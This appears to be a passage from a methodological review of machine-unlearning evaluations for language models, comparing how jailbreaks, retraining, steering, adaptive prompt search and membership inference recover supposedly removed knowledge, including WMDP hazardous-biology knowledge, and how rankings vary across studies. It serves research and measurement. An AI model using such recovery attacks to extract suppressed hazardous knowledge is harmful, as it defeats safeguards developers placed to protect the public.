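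Divergence-driven methods generally withstood in-domain relearning better than the other families, but out-of-domain fine-tuning could reverse this order, with representation methods holding up better. Resistance to jailbreaks tracked resistance to in-domain relearning more closely than resistance to out-of-domain fine-tuning. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because jailbreaks and in-domain relearning both use material from the forgotten subject and test the worst case.

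If these patterns hold generally, the number of constructs may not match the number of attacks. Jailbreaks and in-domain relearning could measure much the same trait even though they need different kinds of access, while two forms of retraining measure different traits.

The evidence for the reversal is thin, though. Excluding methods with an added defense against attack leaves only three divergence-driven methods and two representation methods to compare. Fan and colleagues illustrate the reversal with one pair, NPO and RMU, scored by multiple-choice accuracy. Results also varied within the rejection family, where ELM had almost no resistance to jailbreaks while IDK+AP hardly leaked at all.

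General damage to the models may also explain part of the divergence-driven methods' advantage. The NPO model responded to a free-text WMDP question by repeating a meaningless string. On multiple-choice questions, it gave all four letters nearly the same low score, while RMU mostly changed how the letters ranked. Fan and colleagues themselves suggest that poor text generation may be what protects these models from jailbreaks.

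The results from Diamant and colleagues don't fit the family profile. Their jailbreaks included the same gradient-based method, but RMU was the most resistant of the five unlearning methods they tested on both starting models. Differences in the strength of the unlearning may explain some of the conflict. In the study by Fan and colleagues, the RMU model kept 60% accuracy on general knowledge and the NPO model 46%. On the Llama model that Diamant and colleagues used, RMU kept only 40% and NPO 49%. In both studies, the model that had lost more general knowledge was more resistant. SimNPO is an exception, since it lost even more general knowledge than RMU on the Llama model but resisted poorly.

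Some findings support a common factor. Fan and colleagues report that most methods with an added defense improved against both kinds of retraining and against jailbreaks, even when the defense had a narrower purpose. For example, NPO+SAM modifies NPO so that small changes to the weights have less effect on what the model has forgotten. Such broad improvements would be surprising if the ways of recovering knowledge were entirely independent. But a single defense could also block several separate ones at once.

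In-domain relearning was also the harsher of the two forms of retraining. *RepSelect* (2026) likewise found that none of its additional attacks, which included compression and training on other biology text, recovered more than ordinary relearning for any method. A developer who cares only about the worst case might therefore need just one test. But this doesn't establish how many traits there are, and neither did the retraining attacks that Che and colleagues ran.

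### Internal measures that predict one attack and not another

If all attacks draw on the same leftover knowledge, a measure of that knowledge inside the model should predict the success of every attack. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) tested several such measures. They recorded a model's activations for a question about a subject such as Harry Potter, then subtracted its activations for the same question with invented names. These differences should point in similar directions across questions if the model retains knowledge of the subject, and in scattered directions if it doesn't.

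The measures distinguished Harry Potter from TOFU's invented authors in ten models that had not undergone unlearning. Peleg and colleagues then applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects (Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare), which gave 44 or 45 runs with complete data, depending on the attack. They used four attacks:

- **Steering** changes the model's activations while it answers. It used 25 questions, with 500 replies to each.
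- **In-context examples** place five other questions and answers on the subject before each of 25 questions.
- **Gradient search** uses the weights to find text that makes the answer more likely. It ran for 500 steps on each of five questions.
- **Membership inference** compares the probabilities of 50 forgotten answers with those of 50 retained ones. It tests for traces of removal rather than recovering an answer.

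The full table has nine internal measures and therefore 36 correlations with attack success. Three rows show the pattern, with bold marking correlations that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests:

| Internal measure | Steering | In-context examples | Gradient search | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scatter of the average directions** | 0.00 | **−0.51** | −0.06 | 0.04 |
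| **Spread of the differences** | **0.48** | −0.22 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| **Spread of the raw activations** | 0.27 | 0.05 | **0.45** | 0.29 |

Only six of the 36 correlations were significant. No measure significantly predicted more than one attack, and none predicted membership inference. Two of the three significant predictors of in-context recovery are the same quantity in different forms, so they count as one finding.

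Peleg and colleagues also emphasize that the relationship between scatter and attack success depends on the attack. More scatter went with less recovery from in-context examples but greater success for steering and gradient search. They suggest, but did not test, that in-context recovery needs one coherent direction, whereas the other two attacks benefit from having many.

The change of sign is less striking because it mostly involves different measures. The clearest reversal within one row is for the spread of the differences, at 0.48 for steering and −0.22 for in-context examples. The −0.22 is not distinguishable from zero, but the gap between the two figures is larger than chance would usually produce in 44 independent runs. The contrasts in the bottom row are much weaker. With 44 runs, a correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.65, which includes the row's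 figures for steering and membership inference.

The runs are not independent either, because they share models, methods and subjects. On average, the Shakespeare runs had the least scatter (0.41, compared with 0.55 for Harry Potter and 0.60 for Star Wars) and the largest gain from in-context examples, nearly four percentage points. The other two subjects gained nothing or lost slightly. The unmodified models already had less scatter for Shakespeare, so part of the correlation of −0.51 may reflect differences between subjects rather than the effects of unlearning.

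The attack scores also have problems. Adding in-context examples changed scores by between minus three and plus two questions out of 25. Gradient search scored 100% on many unlearned models but zero on every unmodified model, although the unmodified models contain knowledge about Harry Potter. A test of leftover knowledge should not give that result. According to one figure caption, the Llama-3 models scored zero on this attack under every method, but the per-run table lists 100% for nine of the 15 unlearned Llama-3 models.

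Even with perfect scores, different predictors would not show that two attacks measure unrelated traits. If an internal measure correlates with two attacks at r₁ and r₂, the correlation between the attacks can lie anywhere in the range

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

Scatter has a correlation of −0.51 with in-context examples and 0 with steering, so the correlation between the two attacks could be anywhere from −0.86 to 0.86.

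In the per-run results, success rates for steering and gradient search correlate at 0.48 across 44 unlearned models, but this mostly reflects the difference between broken and working models rather than a common factor. Nine of the models had undergone gradient ascent, a crude method that only raises the loss on the forget set, and their replies under steering contained no words from the answers. Without these nine models, the correlation is −0.13.

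Gains from in-context examples correlate at −0.10 with steering and 0.11 with gradient search across the 44 models. Separate traits would produce correlations this low, but so would unreliable scores. The gradient-search score is based on five questions, so a single success or failure moves it by 20 percentage points.

Another analysis by Peleg and colleagues gives more support to a single quantity. They tested an older measure that compares a model's activations before and after unlearning. The more similar the activations were, the more each of the four attacks tended to recover. The correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.43, though only those for steering and gradient search were significant after correction. General damage could again contribute to these correlations, since a method that badly damages a model also changes its activations a great deal.

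### Recognizing a person without the name

A question can also test a fact without naming the person the fact is about. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) unlearned facts about Elon Musk from two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama-3. They then described Musk without naming him and asked which of several other facts applied to the same person. Answering would normally require identifying the person. They included only questions that the original model had answered correctly by identifying Musk, so the score before unlearning was 100%.

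After NPO, Qwen's word overlap on direct questions fell from 0.31 to 0.11, and the correct answers became about a thousand times less predictable to the model. It still answered 65% of the indirect questions, and Musk's name appeared in 92% of its written reasoning. When Maharjan and Liu told Qwen not to mention the name while reasoning, its accuracy fell to 63% on 50 questions it had previously answered correctly, so the name was helping the model reach the answer.

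The gap between direct and indirect questions was less clear under the other two methods, both based on raising the loss. Qwen's word overlap hardly fell (to 0.27 and 0.28), so the models had not clearly passed the direct test. Llama did worse on both tests, but its accuracy on indirect questions about other people also fell, from 100% to between 37% and 52%, so it had lost a good deal besides its knowledge of Musk.

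Maharjan and Liu repeated the experiment with NPO on other people. For well-known people, the name still appeared in more than 74% of the written reasoning. For obscure people, it never appeared, yet the models answered 60% to 90% of the indirect questions correctly. The models may have connected the two facts without identifying the person.

These results show that a model can stop giving the expected reply to a question that names its subject and still use related knowledge. But they don't isolate the effect of the name, because the tests also differed in method and content. The direct test scored free-text answers by word overlap, while the indirect test used multiple choice and let the model reason first. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the trait and the method changed together. The forget set consisted of 300 generated questions and answers, while the indirect questions came from Wikipedia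 facts, some of which the unlearning may never have targeted.

### From separate routes to separate traits

Tests that work through different mechanisms can still measure the same trait. The vocabulary test and block puzzle in Cronbach and Meehl's example required different skills, but their scores correlated. Similarly, sampling, jailbreaks and retraining could exploit different parts of a model and still rank models in nearly the same order, for instance if stronger unlearning tended to make all three less effective at recovering the knowledge.

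Conversely, two attacks with a similar mechanism could rank models differently if the sample included an unlearning method that blocked only one of them. Correlations between attacks depend on which models are tested, so new unlearning methods can change them even if the attacks stay the same.

A good argument for several constructs is that whole families of methods have opposite strengths and weaknesses across the tests. As with the invented Models R, S and T, differences in the tests' sensitivity alone could not produce a real crossover.

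Two models can swap ranks between two tests by chance. But chance is an unlikely explanation if every member of one family does better on one test and every member of another does better on the second. One family mainly changes the model's outputs and the other mainly changes its activations, which could explain the pattern. We would expect this pattern if robustness were several separate traits, and it would be much stronger evidence for that view than the comparison of NPO and SimNPO.

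The study by Fan and colleagues comes closest to showing this, but it covers only one starting model, one subject and five methods without added defenses. General damage to the models could also explain the crossover they found. A model that produces gibberish resists jailbreaks, but training it on ordinary tasks may repair its ability to answer and expose whatever knowledge is left. A less damaged model would gain less from such training. The scores would then depend on two quantities rather than the one that the single-construct account allows, but only one of the two would concern the removed knowledge.

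## The case that removal is relative to a reference and an attacker

The arguments for one construct and for several both look for robustness inside the model. On a third view, a removal score describes a relationship between a model, a standard for how a model without the knowledge would behave, and an attacker with particular access and effort. One way to write this is

excess recovery = what the attacker recovers from the model − what the same attacker recovers from the reference model.

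In the example of the bus route to Hel, the unlearned models revealed nothing in one greedy reply, but both they and the reference model produced the right number within 64 samples. The unlearned models therefore pass if the attacker gets one try. If the attacker gets 64 tries, they fail if the answer must never appear, but may pass if they only have to match the reference model.

On this view, an overall robustness score is an index, like the Apgar score for newborns. Whoever designs the robustness score chooses the standard, the attackers and the weights. They can defend those choices, but they can't determine the right ones by analyzing test results.

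### Matching a retrained model

The most direct case for judging removal against a reference model is a position paper by Yoon and colleagues, *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*. Because training involves randomness, retraining on the retain set could produce any of a range of models. In their definition, unlearning succeeds if the models it produces are close enough to that range:

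distance(unlearned models, retrained models) ≤ τ,

where τ is a tolerance that the tester chooses. The tester also chooses the distance, which can compare weights or compare behavior on a given set of prompts. Only the retrained baseline is fixed.

Yoon and colleagues object to most forget scores because they count any failure to give the stored answer as success. A model that refuses every question about the forget set gets the best possible score, while a retrained model, whose guesses would often be partly right, does worse. Researchers then develop methods that do well on these scores, so "better unlearning" comes to mean more reliable suppression.

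In their example, a company trains a model, without permission, on mathematical solutions written by another company's model. If the company later has to make its model unlearn the solutions, the model could refuse the original problems and pass the usual tests while keeping the general skill it gained. To detect this, a tester would compare it on new problems with a model retrained without the solutions. The comparison would also show which skills should stay, because the retrained model would have them too.

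Yoon and colleagues accept that non-disclosure is a worthwhile goal and ask only that researchers call it something else. A developer worried about biological weapons would not be satisfied with a model that matches the reference if the reference can help build such weapons. Their definition therefore doesn't set one standard for every purpose.

### When more forgetting means less privacy

Dorna and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on a small Llama model that had to forget 20 of the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark. Much of the ranking reversed depending on the standard used. Their memorization score combines four forget scores, including extraction strength and the truth ratio, and is higher when the model has forgotten more. Their privacy score combines four membership inference tests, which try to detect whether a text was in the training data. It is 1 if the tests give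 the same results on the unlearned model as on the reference model.

| | Memorization score | Distance from the reference's 0.31 | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GradDiff** | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.003 |
| **AltPO** | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| **IdkDPO** | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| **NPO** | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| **RMU** | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| **SimNPO** | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| **UNDIAL** | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
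| **IdkNLL** | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| **Reference model** | 0.31 | 0 | 1.00 |
| **Original model** | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

Of the eight methods Dorna and colleagues compare, GradDiff ranks first on memorization and last on privacy, while SimNPO ranks sixth on memorization and first on privacy. They don't report a correlation between memorization and privacy, but their scores give a rank correlation of about −0.76. With so few methods, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.95.

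The middle column suggests that the two scores conflict mainly because they define the best result differently, not because they measure opposed traits. The memorization score always improves with more forgetting, while the privacy score is best when a model matches the reference model. The reference model never saw the forgotten authors, but it still scores only 0.31 on memorization because parts of the answers are predictable. If we rank the methods by how close they come to 0.31, the rank correlation with privacy is 0.90.

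How far unlearning pushed the model could therefore produce the whole pattern alone. Of the two methods that stopped short of 0.31, the one that forgot more has the higher privacy score. Among the six that went past 0.31, the privacy score never rises with further forgetting. A sample of models that were unlearned more lightly might show a positive correlation between the same two scores.

An attacker can detect a model that has forgotten more than the reference because it predicts the forgotten text unusually badly. The privacy score in the MUSE benchmark is therefore positive for too much forgetting and negative for too little. Four of the eight methods that Dorna and colleagues tested have lower privacy scores than the original model, which had unlearned nothing.

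The overall ranking of methods depends on which scores are combined. Dorna and colleagues combined memorization, privacy and utility (the model's remaining abilities) using a harmonic mean, an average that one very low score pulls down sharply. SimNPO came first with 0.53 and GradDiff last with 0.009. When they left privacy out, GradDiff came first with 0.87 and SimNPO sixth with 0.49. Without privacy, the reference model would score 0.47 (the printed 0.58 seems to include privacy), so six methods would outrank the model they are supposed to imitate.

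Using an ordinary average of the three scores instead of the harmonic mean would also move GradDiff from last place to second. The harmonic mean is reasonable if a method's other scores shouldn't make up for a complete failure on privacy, but that choice doesn't follow from the data.

Dorna and colleagues' tuning may also have strengthened the reversal. They ran 27 tuning trials for each method and selected models by memorization and utility. They left out privacy because measuring it requires a reference model, which developers rarely have. This selection favors models that forget beyond the reference level, so gentler versions of the same methods might have better privacy scores.

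### What over-forgetting looks like

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, show how a model that has forgotten too much differs from one that never learned. They asked several models what the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, one of TOFU's invented authors, does for a living. A reference model spread probability over plausible jobs, giving about 30% to "a professional videographer" and 15% to "a respected dermatologist in Taipei". After NPO, the model gave the videographer answer a probability of about one in 80 billion and produced gibberish that mentioned hairdressers and electricians. After gradient ascent, it repeated the word "narratives".

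To measure such differences, Cho and colleagues sample 100 replies per question from each model and compare how probable both models find them:

FADE = average of log(p_ref ÷ p_unl) over the reference model's replies + average of log(p_unl ÷ p_ref) over the unlearned model's replies,

where p_ref and p_unl are the probabilities that the reference and unlearned models give to a reply. A value of 0 means that the two models behave identically.

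Suppose a reference model that never learned Oda Brekkhus's birthplace is asked for it and outputs Oslo 49% of the time, Bergen 49%, Vardø 1% and "I don't know" 1%. The original model outputs the correct answer, Vardø, 97% of the time and each of the other replies 1%. An unlearned model outputs "I don't know" 97% of the time and each of the others 1%. The original and unlearned models are both 8.1 from the reference. The unlearned model rarely outputs the correct birthplace, but it is no closer to the reference than the original model is.

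Cho and colleagues tested five unlearning methods on TOFU, and none brought a model nearly as close to the reference as two reference models trained with different random seeds are to each other. With gradient ascent and GradDiff, the distance from the reference grew as unlearning continued. Cho and colleagues found the same problem in image generators that had to forget Van Gogh's style. Reference models used a consistent but wrong style, while the methods that best avoided Van Gogh's style produced images with no particular style, from which an observer would be able to tell what had been removed. All four methods tested on image generators increased the distance from the reference, from 108 before unlearning to between 149 and 328 afterwards, while two reference models were about 2 apart.

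Even with a reference model, the tester has to decide what to compare. In one case, gradient ascent improved a model's Forget Quality from −20.73 to −5.03 (on a logarithmic scale where 0 is best), but the model still repeated stored answers word for word. When Cho and colleagues computed the score from the original answers instead of TOFU's paraphrases, it was −31.05. The reference also varies between training runs. Three reference models that differed only in their random seeds assigned probabilities of about 30%, 6% and 0.2% to the videographer answer.

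Whether removal appears to have worked can also depend on which part of the model is tested. In *RULER*, Cosma and Finke (2026) tested four unlearning methods on small networks that classify records such as bank customers or patients. On average, all four passed the usual tests of the networks' outputs. But in 10 of 12 combinations of method and forget-set size, the networks' internal activity differed measurably more from a retrained network's on forgotten records than on retained ones. These differences were small and sensitive to how they were calculated. In a simpler analysis, replacing a median with a mean reduced the number of significant results from 12 to 3.

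Over-forgetting and under-forgetting can also occur in the same model. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) notes that most methods apply the same effort to every item and have no reliable rule for when to stop. The model then forgets some items more than the reference does and others less, so its average could match the reference while few of its individual facts do.

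### Each level of access as its own question

Whether two models are "indistinguishable" depends partly on the attacker. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) treats membership inference as a measure of the distance between unlearned and retrained models. The attacker tries to tell whether the model has forgotten a text or never saw it, and the harder this is, the closer the models are. But a better attacker might still tell the models apart, so a pass shows only that this one could not.

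Nearly all studies of this kind score the attacker's average success on randomly chosen examples. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that this average understates the leak. Suppose an attacker can identify 20 people out of 1,000 with certainty and guesses about the other 980. The attacker is right about 510 times, or 51%, which is close to chance even though 20 people have no privacy.

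Attackers also differ in which models they can access. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) classifies attacks partly by whether they need only the unlearned model or the original as well. An attacker may have both if a company published the original model's weights before someone requested a removal. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) shows that this attacker can defeat even exact unlearning, which retrains the model without the deleted data. The attacker can use differences between the two models' predictions to extract significantly more of the deleted text.

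If the unlearned model is itself a reference model, its excess recovery is zero by definition, even when the attacker gets the text. Perfect indistinguishability from the reference therefore doesn't guarantee that the text is irrecoverable, and a tester has to choose the standard and the attacker separately.

*PrivUn* (2026) reports that after NPO, the recovery rate for personal information was 0.2% in one attack setting and 38.1% in another. These rates measure different security risks, and their average of 19% describes neither attack. A company that offers its model only through a chat window may care about just one of them, while a company that publishes the weights has to plan for attackers who can retrain the model.

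### Does the reference model exist?

One objection is that retraining a frontier model to check each removal is too expensive. Yoon and colleagues reply that this makes a claim of unlearning hard to test but doesn't change what the claim means. They suggest using and disclosing a substitute, such as a smaller retrained model or a copy saved before the model saw the forget set. This is practical for facts added late in training. For hazardous knowledge spread through years of internet text, there may be no such copy, and a smaller model may not have learned the same things.

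Such knowledge also has no clear boundary. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* gives the example of removing Spiderman from an image generator. Deleting every copyrighted picture would leave photographs of people in Spiderman costumes, while deleting everything related to spiders, comic books or the colors red and blue would remove far too much. Each choice of what to delete produces a different reference model, and that choice is partly arbitrary.

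Some unlearning methods cannot reliably reach the reference even when it exists. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that use only the forget set. It proves, for a simple linear model, that if two copies learn the same data in different orders, gradient ascent drives their predictions apart exponentially. The copies therefore cannot both stay close to one reference.

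Yu and colleagues then trained language models on four datasets in sequence, changing only the position of the forget set. The other three datasets stayed in the same order, so all four versions share a reference. After one pass of NPO, the log-probability of the forgotten responses in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell by 2.2 if the forget set had come first and by 0.7 if it had come last. The proof doesn't cover the eight methods that Dorna and colleagues compared, because all of them also train on the retain set.

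Other researchers try to avoid using a retrained model. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) proposes a criterion that doesn't require one and proves that a model that meets it and stays useful also approximately meets the retraining standard. Cosma and Finke check whether the network's internal activity is similar for forgotten and retained records. They measure how similar each forgotten record is to its nearest retained record and rank that similarity among the same measurements for retained records. The average rank should be in the middle, and a lower one suggests over-forgetting. But typical values differ greatly between datasets, so Cosma and Finke recommend the measure only for diagnosing one dataset at a time. These approaches make testing easier, but they still depend on a standard that someone chose.

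Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, go further and argue that unlearning isn't a property of the finished model. Different batches of data can produce almost the same training step, so a company could replace the deleted data in its training records with other data that leads to the same weights. The same model would then count as both unlearned and not unlearned. They conclude that an auditor can check only the procedure.

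Such forgery is difficult. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that existing forgeries leave errors that are often several orders of magnitude larger than those from honestly repeating the training, so an auditor could detect them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about the data, a randomly chosen example is extremely unlikely to work as a replacement. Even a perfect forgery would matter more for legal compliance than for security, because two models with identical weights respond identically to the same attack, regardless of their training records.

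### Can an index predict new attacks?

Che and colleagues predicted the strongest input attack from a few others, and J-Access predicted how much a model would recover after retraining. If a robustness score were only a definition, we would have no reason to expect it to predict attacks outside the index, so these results are good evidence that the scores reflect something real in the models.

People who hold the relative view can accept this if they give up the claim that there is nothing inside the model to measure. A developer can define an index for release decisions while researchers study the properties that cause its components to rise and fall together. Successful predictions also don't show that one property accounts for robustness against every attacker. Che and colleagues found that input attacks correlated strongly with one another but less consistently with attacks on the model's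 internals.

A further objection is that scores can depend on the attacker even if there is only one trait, because tests can differ in sensitivity. NPO's recovery rates of 0.2% and 38.1% could come from a less sensitive and a more sensitive test of the same trait.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) offers some support for the view that robustness is a single trait. Its unlearning method, PARS, trains a model to defeat a probe that detects the forgotten knowledge in its activations. PARS did better than existing methods on membership inference, leak@k, relearning and jailbreaks, although the training directly targeted only the traces in the activations. We would expect this if all four tests depend on the same leftover knowledge, but one method could also block several separate ways of recovering or detecting it.

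Differences in sensitivity can explain the scores only if the attackers fall on a single scale from weak to strong, and some don't. An attacker with an old copy of the model and an attacker with unlimited queries to the new one each have an advantage the other lacks. Sensitivity also can't explain why more forgetting can improve one of the memorization and privacy scores and worsen the other.

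## Do rankings differ because of the measure or the test setting?

The three accounts of robustness make different predictions about rankings. If every test measures how much knowledge is left, two tests should rank unlearning methods similarly, apart from noise. If resistance to each kind of attack is a separate trait, the ranking should change with the attack. If a score describes a model together with a standard and an attacker, the ranking could change with any part of the test, including the questions, the scorer and the starting model.

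Several studies list scores for the same methods on more than one test, so we can roughly check whether the tests rank the methods similarly. This check uses Spearman's rank correlation, an ordinary correlation calculated on ranks instead of scores. It is 1 when two tests put the methods in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. Tied methods share the average of their ranks. The studies don't report the rank correlations below, which are calculated from their published scores.

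### Three attacks on the same models

Rybak and colleagues tested seven methods on TOFU with a plain question, 1,000 random replies and their adaptive search. The table shows the share of answers recovered, with the rank from most to least leaky in parentheses:

| Method | Plain question | 1,000 random replies | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SimNPO** | 2% (2) | 45.25% (1) | 60% (1) |
| **NPO** | 4.75% (1) | 18.75% (2) | 36.25% (2) |
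| **AltPO** | 1.5% (3) | 13.25% (3) | 30% (3) |
| **IdkDPO** | 0% (6.5) | 4.75% (4) | 22% (4.5) |
| **IdkNLL** | 0.5% (4) | 3.25% (5) | 22% (4.5) |
| **RMU** | 0.25% (5) | 1.75% (6.5) | 16.5% (6) |
| **GradDiff** | 0% (6.5) | 1.75% (6.5) | 8.25% (7) |

To correlate the plain question with the adaptive search, subtract the average rank, 4, from every rank and multiply each method's two results. SimNPO contributes (−2) × (−3) = 6. The seven products are 6, 6, 1, 1.25, 0, 2 and 7.5, which add up to 23.75. Then divide by the sum of the squared differences from 4. This sum is 27.5 for both tests, so the correlation is 23.75 ÷ 27.5 = 0.86. (If the two sums differed, the divisor would be the square root of their product.)

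The same calculation gives a correlation of 0.98 between the 1,000 random replies and the adaptive search. On WMDP, where Rybak and colleagues tested six methods, the adaptive search has a correlation of 0.94 with the plain question and the same correlation with the 1,000 replies. If two tests were unrelated, a correlation as strong as 0.86 with seven methods, or 0.94 with six, would occur only about 2% of the time.

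The plain-question ranks at the bottom of the table reflect differences of at most two answers, since the four least leaky methods revealed zero, zero, one and two answers out of 400. Treating these four methods as tied changes the correlation only to 0.87.

The plain and adaptive results agree partly because the adaptive search begins by asking the original question and counts a leak as a success, so every plain leak is also an adaptive one. Subtracting the plain leaks from the adaptive total lowers the correlation to 0.81 on TOFU but leaves it at 0.94 on WMDP.

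The tests also share their questions. For WMDP, Rybak and colleagues report a separate accuracy score, apparently from the full set of biology questions rather than just the 100 used in the attacks. This score correlates at 0.84 with the adaptive search results but at only 0.72 with the plain-question results on the 100 questions. The UNDIAL model, for example, answered 35% correctly on one plain-question test and 26% on the other. These two tests differ in little but the choice of questions, yet they agree less well than a plain question and an adaptive attack do on the same questions.

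Even so, sampling and the adaptive search disagree on TOFU only about methods that are tied or nearly tied.

### Free replies and stored answers

Rybak and colleagues also give three forget scores for five of the TOFU methods (SimNPO, NPO, AltPO, IdkDPO and IdkNLL). With the three attacks, that makes six measures of the same five methods, enough for a small matrix of rank correlations:

| | Plain question | 1,000 replies | Adaptive search | ROUGE-L | Probability |
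|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1,000 replies** | 0.80 | | | | |
| **Adaptive search** | 0.87 | 0.97 | | | |
| **ROUGE-L** | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 | | |
| **Probability** | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.10 | |
| **Extraction** | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

The plain question, the 1,000 replies, the adaptive search and ROUGE-L all use text that the model generates, and their scores correlate with one another at 0.80 to 0.97. The probability and extraction scores start from the stored answer. They correlate with each other at 0.90, but with the other four at only −0.30 to 0.40.

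ROUGE-L, probability and extraction are all supposed to measure forgetting on plain questions, but ROUGE-L is nearly uncorrelated with the other two. It correlates much better with the adaptive search, which is supposed to measure something else. Campbell and Fiske warned about this pattern. Whether two scores correlate seems to depend more on how the tester obtains them than on which property they are supposed to measure.

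IdkNLL causes most of the split. Its replies overlap least with the stored answers (0.02 on ROUGE-L), but it gives those answers an average probability of 0.55, the highest of the five methods. This is probably because IdkNLL trains the model to reply "I don't know" but never directly lowers the probability of the true answer. Once a tester supplies the beginning of that answer, the model is past the point where it would decline. IdkDPO, which does train against the true answer, gives it a probability of almost zero. Without IdkNLL, every correlation in the matrix is at least 0.40.

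Five methods are also too few for a firm statistical conclusion. They can be ranked in 120 ways, and the rankings from two unrelated tests would have a correlation of at least 0.90, positive or negative, about 8% of the time. Only a perfect match or a perfect reversal is significant at the usual 5% level. These rankings alone therefore can't establish that the scoring format matters, but other studies have changed the format more directly.

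*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) compared scoring a model's multiple-choice answers by the most probable letter with scoring them by the most probable answer text. Retraining an unlearned model restored the original model's accuracy under letter scoring, but similar attacks did not produce a similar recovery under text scoring. A tester could therefore reach opposite conclusions about resistance to retraining depending on the scoring method.

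Even the position of the correct answer can affect an unlearning score. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026), GradDiff's score rose from 76 to 100 when the researchers moved the correct options to D. The damaged model tended to choose A whatever the question was, which looked like remaining knowledge when A was often correct and like successful forgetting after the move.

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) tested several question formats and found more errors on true-or-false questions than on multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank ones. Guessing doesn't explain the difference from multiple choice, because a guess is more likely to be right with only two options. Errors were also common on questions that give an assertion and a reason and ask whether the reason explains the assertion. On these, the models often judged both statements correctly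 but failed to connect them, which could be due to weak reasoning rather than forgetting.

Changing the scorer doesn't always change the rankings. Fan and colleagues graded free-text answers from 12 unlearned models with a small language classifier, a larger one and GPT-4o-mini. The small classifier and GPT-4o-mini ranked the methods almost identically, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Changing the answer format made a much bigger difference. NPO and RMU scored 28% and 27% on multiple-choice questions, but in free text, 2% of NPO's answers and 16% of RMU's contained the correct information. Part of that gap comes from NPO's damaged ability to write, so the free-text score doesn't measure only knowledge either.

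### One attack, two benchmarks

Rybak and colleagues used their adaptive search on both TOFU and WMDP, with five methods in common. The two orders have a rank correlation of 0.05:

| Share of answers recovered | SimNPO | NPO | IdkDPO | IdkNLL | GradDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TOFU** | 60% | 36.25% | 22% | 22% | 8.25% |
| **WMDP** | 33% | 60% | 69% | 93% | 31% |

The two benchmarks rank the methods in nearly opposite orders, except that GradDiff is the least leaky on both. The correlation is −0.95 without GradDiff and near zero with it.

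The two "I don't know" methods are among the less leaky on TOFU but the leakiest on WMDP. This could be another effect of the scoring format. On TOFU the search has to make the model state the answer, while on WMDP it only has to make the correct letter the most probable of four. A model that has learned to decline to answer questions may still rank the correct letter highest.

If rankings differ because of the measure, TOFU's probability score should predict the WMDP results better than its ROUGE-L score does. Five methods have all three figures, with UNDIAL in place of GradDiff and AltPO. Across these methods, leakage on WMDP correlates at 0.50 with the probability score and at −0.80 with ROUGE-L, as this explanation predicts. But leakage correlates at only 0.15 with the extraction score, which should behave like the probability score.

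It is also unclear whether the methods match. The study's table labels the model that leaks most on WMDP as IDKNLL, but the text calls it "IDK, AP", which looks like IDK+AP, a related method with a different training objective. Leaving this model out raises the correlation between the benchmarks from 0.05 to 0.20 and lowers the correlation with the probability score from 0.50 to zero, so the format explanation depends heavily on one model whose identity is uncertain. If the model is IDK+AP, its 93% leakage contrasts sharply with Fan and colleagues' finding that a gradient-based jailbreak recovered almost nothing from IDK+AP on the same benchmark.

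The benchmarks also use different facts and starting models of different sizes. The starting model alone can change how methods rank. Diamant and colleagues found that NPO and SimNPO swapped places between Llama and Zephyr. In Peleg and colleagues' experiments, gradient ascent was the only method that consistently brought the steering attack close to chance on all three starting models.

### Two studies of TOFU

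Studies that use the same benchmark can still disagree. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* based its attack on the search by Rybak and colleagues but changed much of the setting. It tested 3-billion-parameter models on forgetting two authors, while the earlier study used 1-billion-parameter models and 20 authors. It also used a different language model to write the prompts, a judge trained on TOFU and a much lower threshold for counting a leak.

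| Attack success rate | SimNPO | NPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20 authors, 1 billion parameters** | 60% | 36.25% | 30% | 16.5% |
| **2 authors, 3 billion parameters** | 74.7% | 72.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |

The rank correlation between the two tests is −0.80. With only four methods, unrelated tests would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, a third of the time, and even a perfect reversal of the ranking would not be statistically significant.

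The order of three methods in the later study is also close to arbitrary, because NPO, SimNPO and AltPO leaked similar numbers of answers (233, 239 and 241 of 320). Reordering them could move the correlation anywhere between −0.20 and −1. The remaining disagreement is about RMU, which leaked least in one study and most in the other.

RMU's poor result in the later study comes mainly from three of the eight prompt styles:

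| Prompt style | RMU | The other three methods |
|---|---|---|
| **Multiple choice** | 70% | 45–50% |
| **Structured reasoning** | 82.5% | 60–65% |
| **Completing a text** | 95% | 72.5–77.5% |
| **Average of the other five styles** | 85.5% | 80.5–84.5% |

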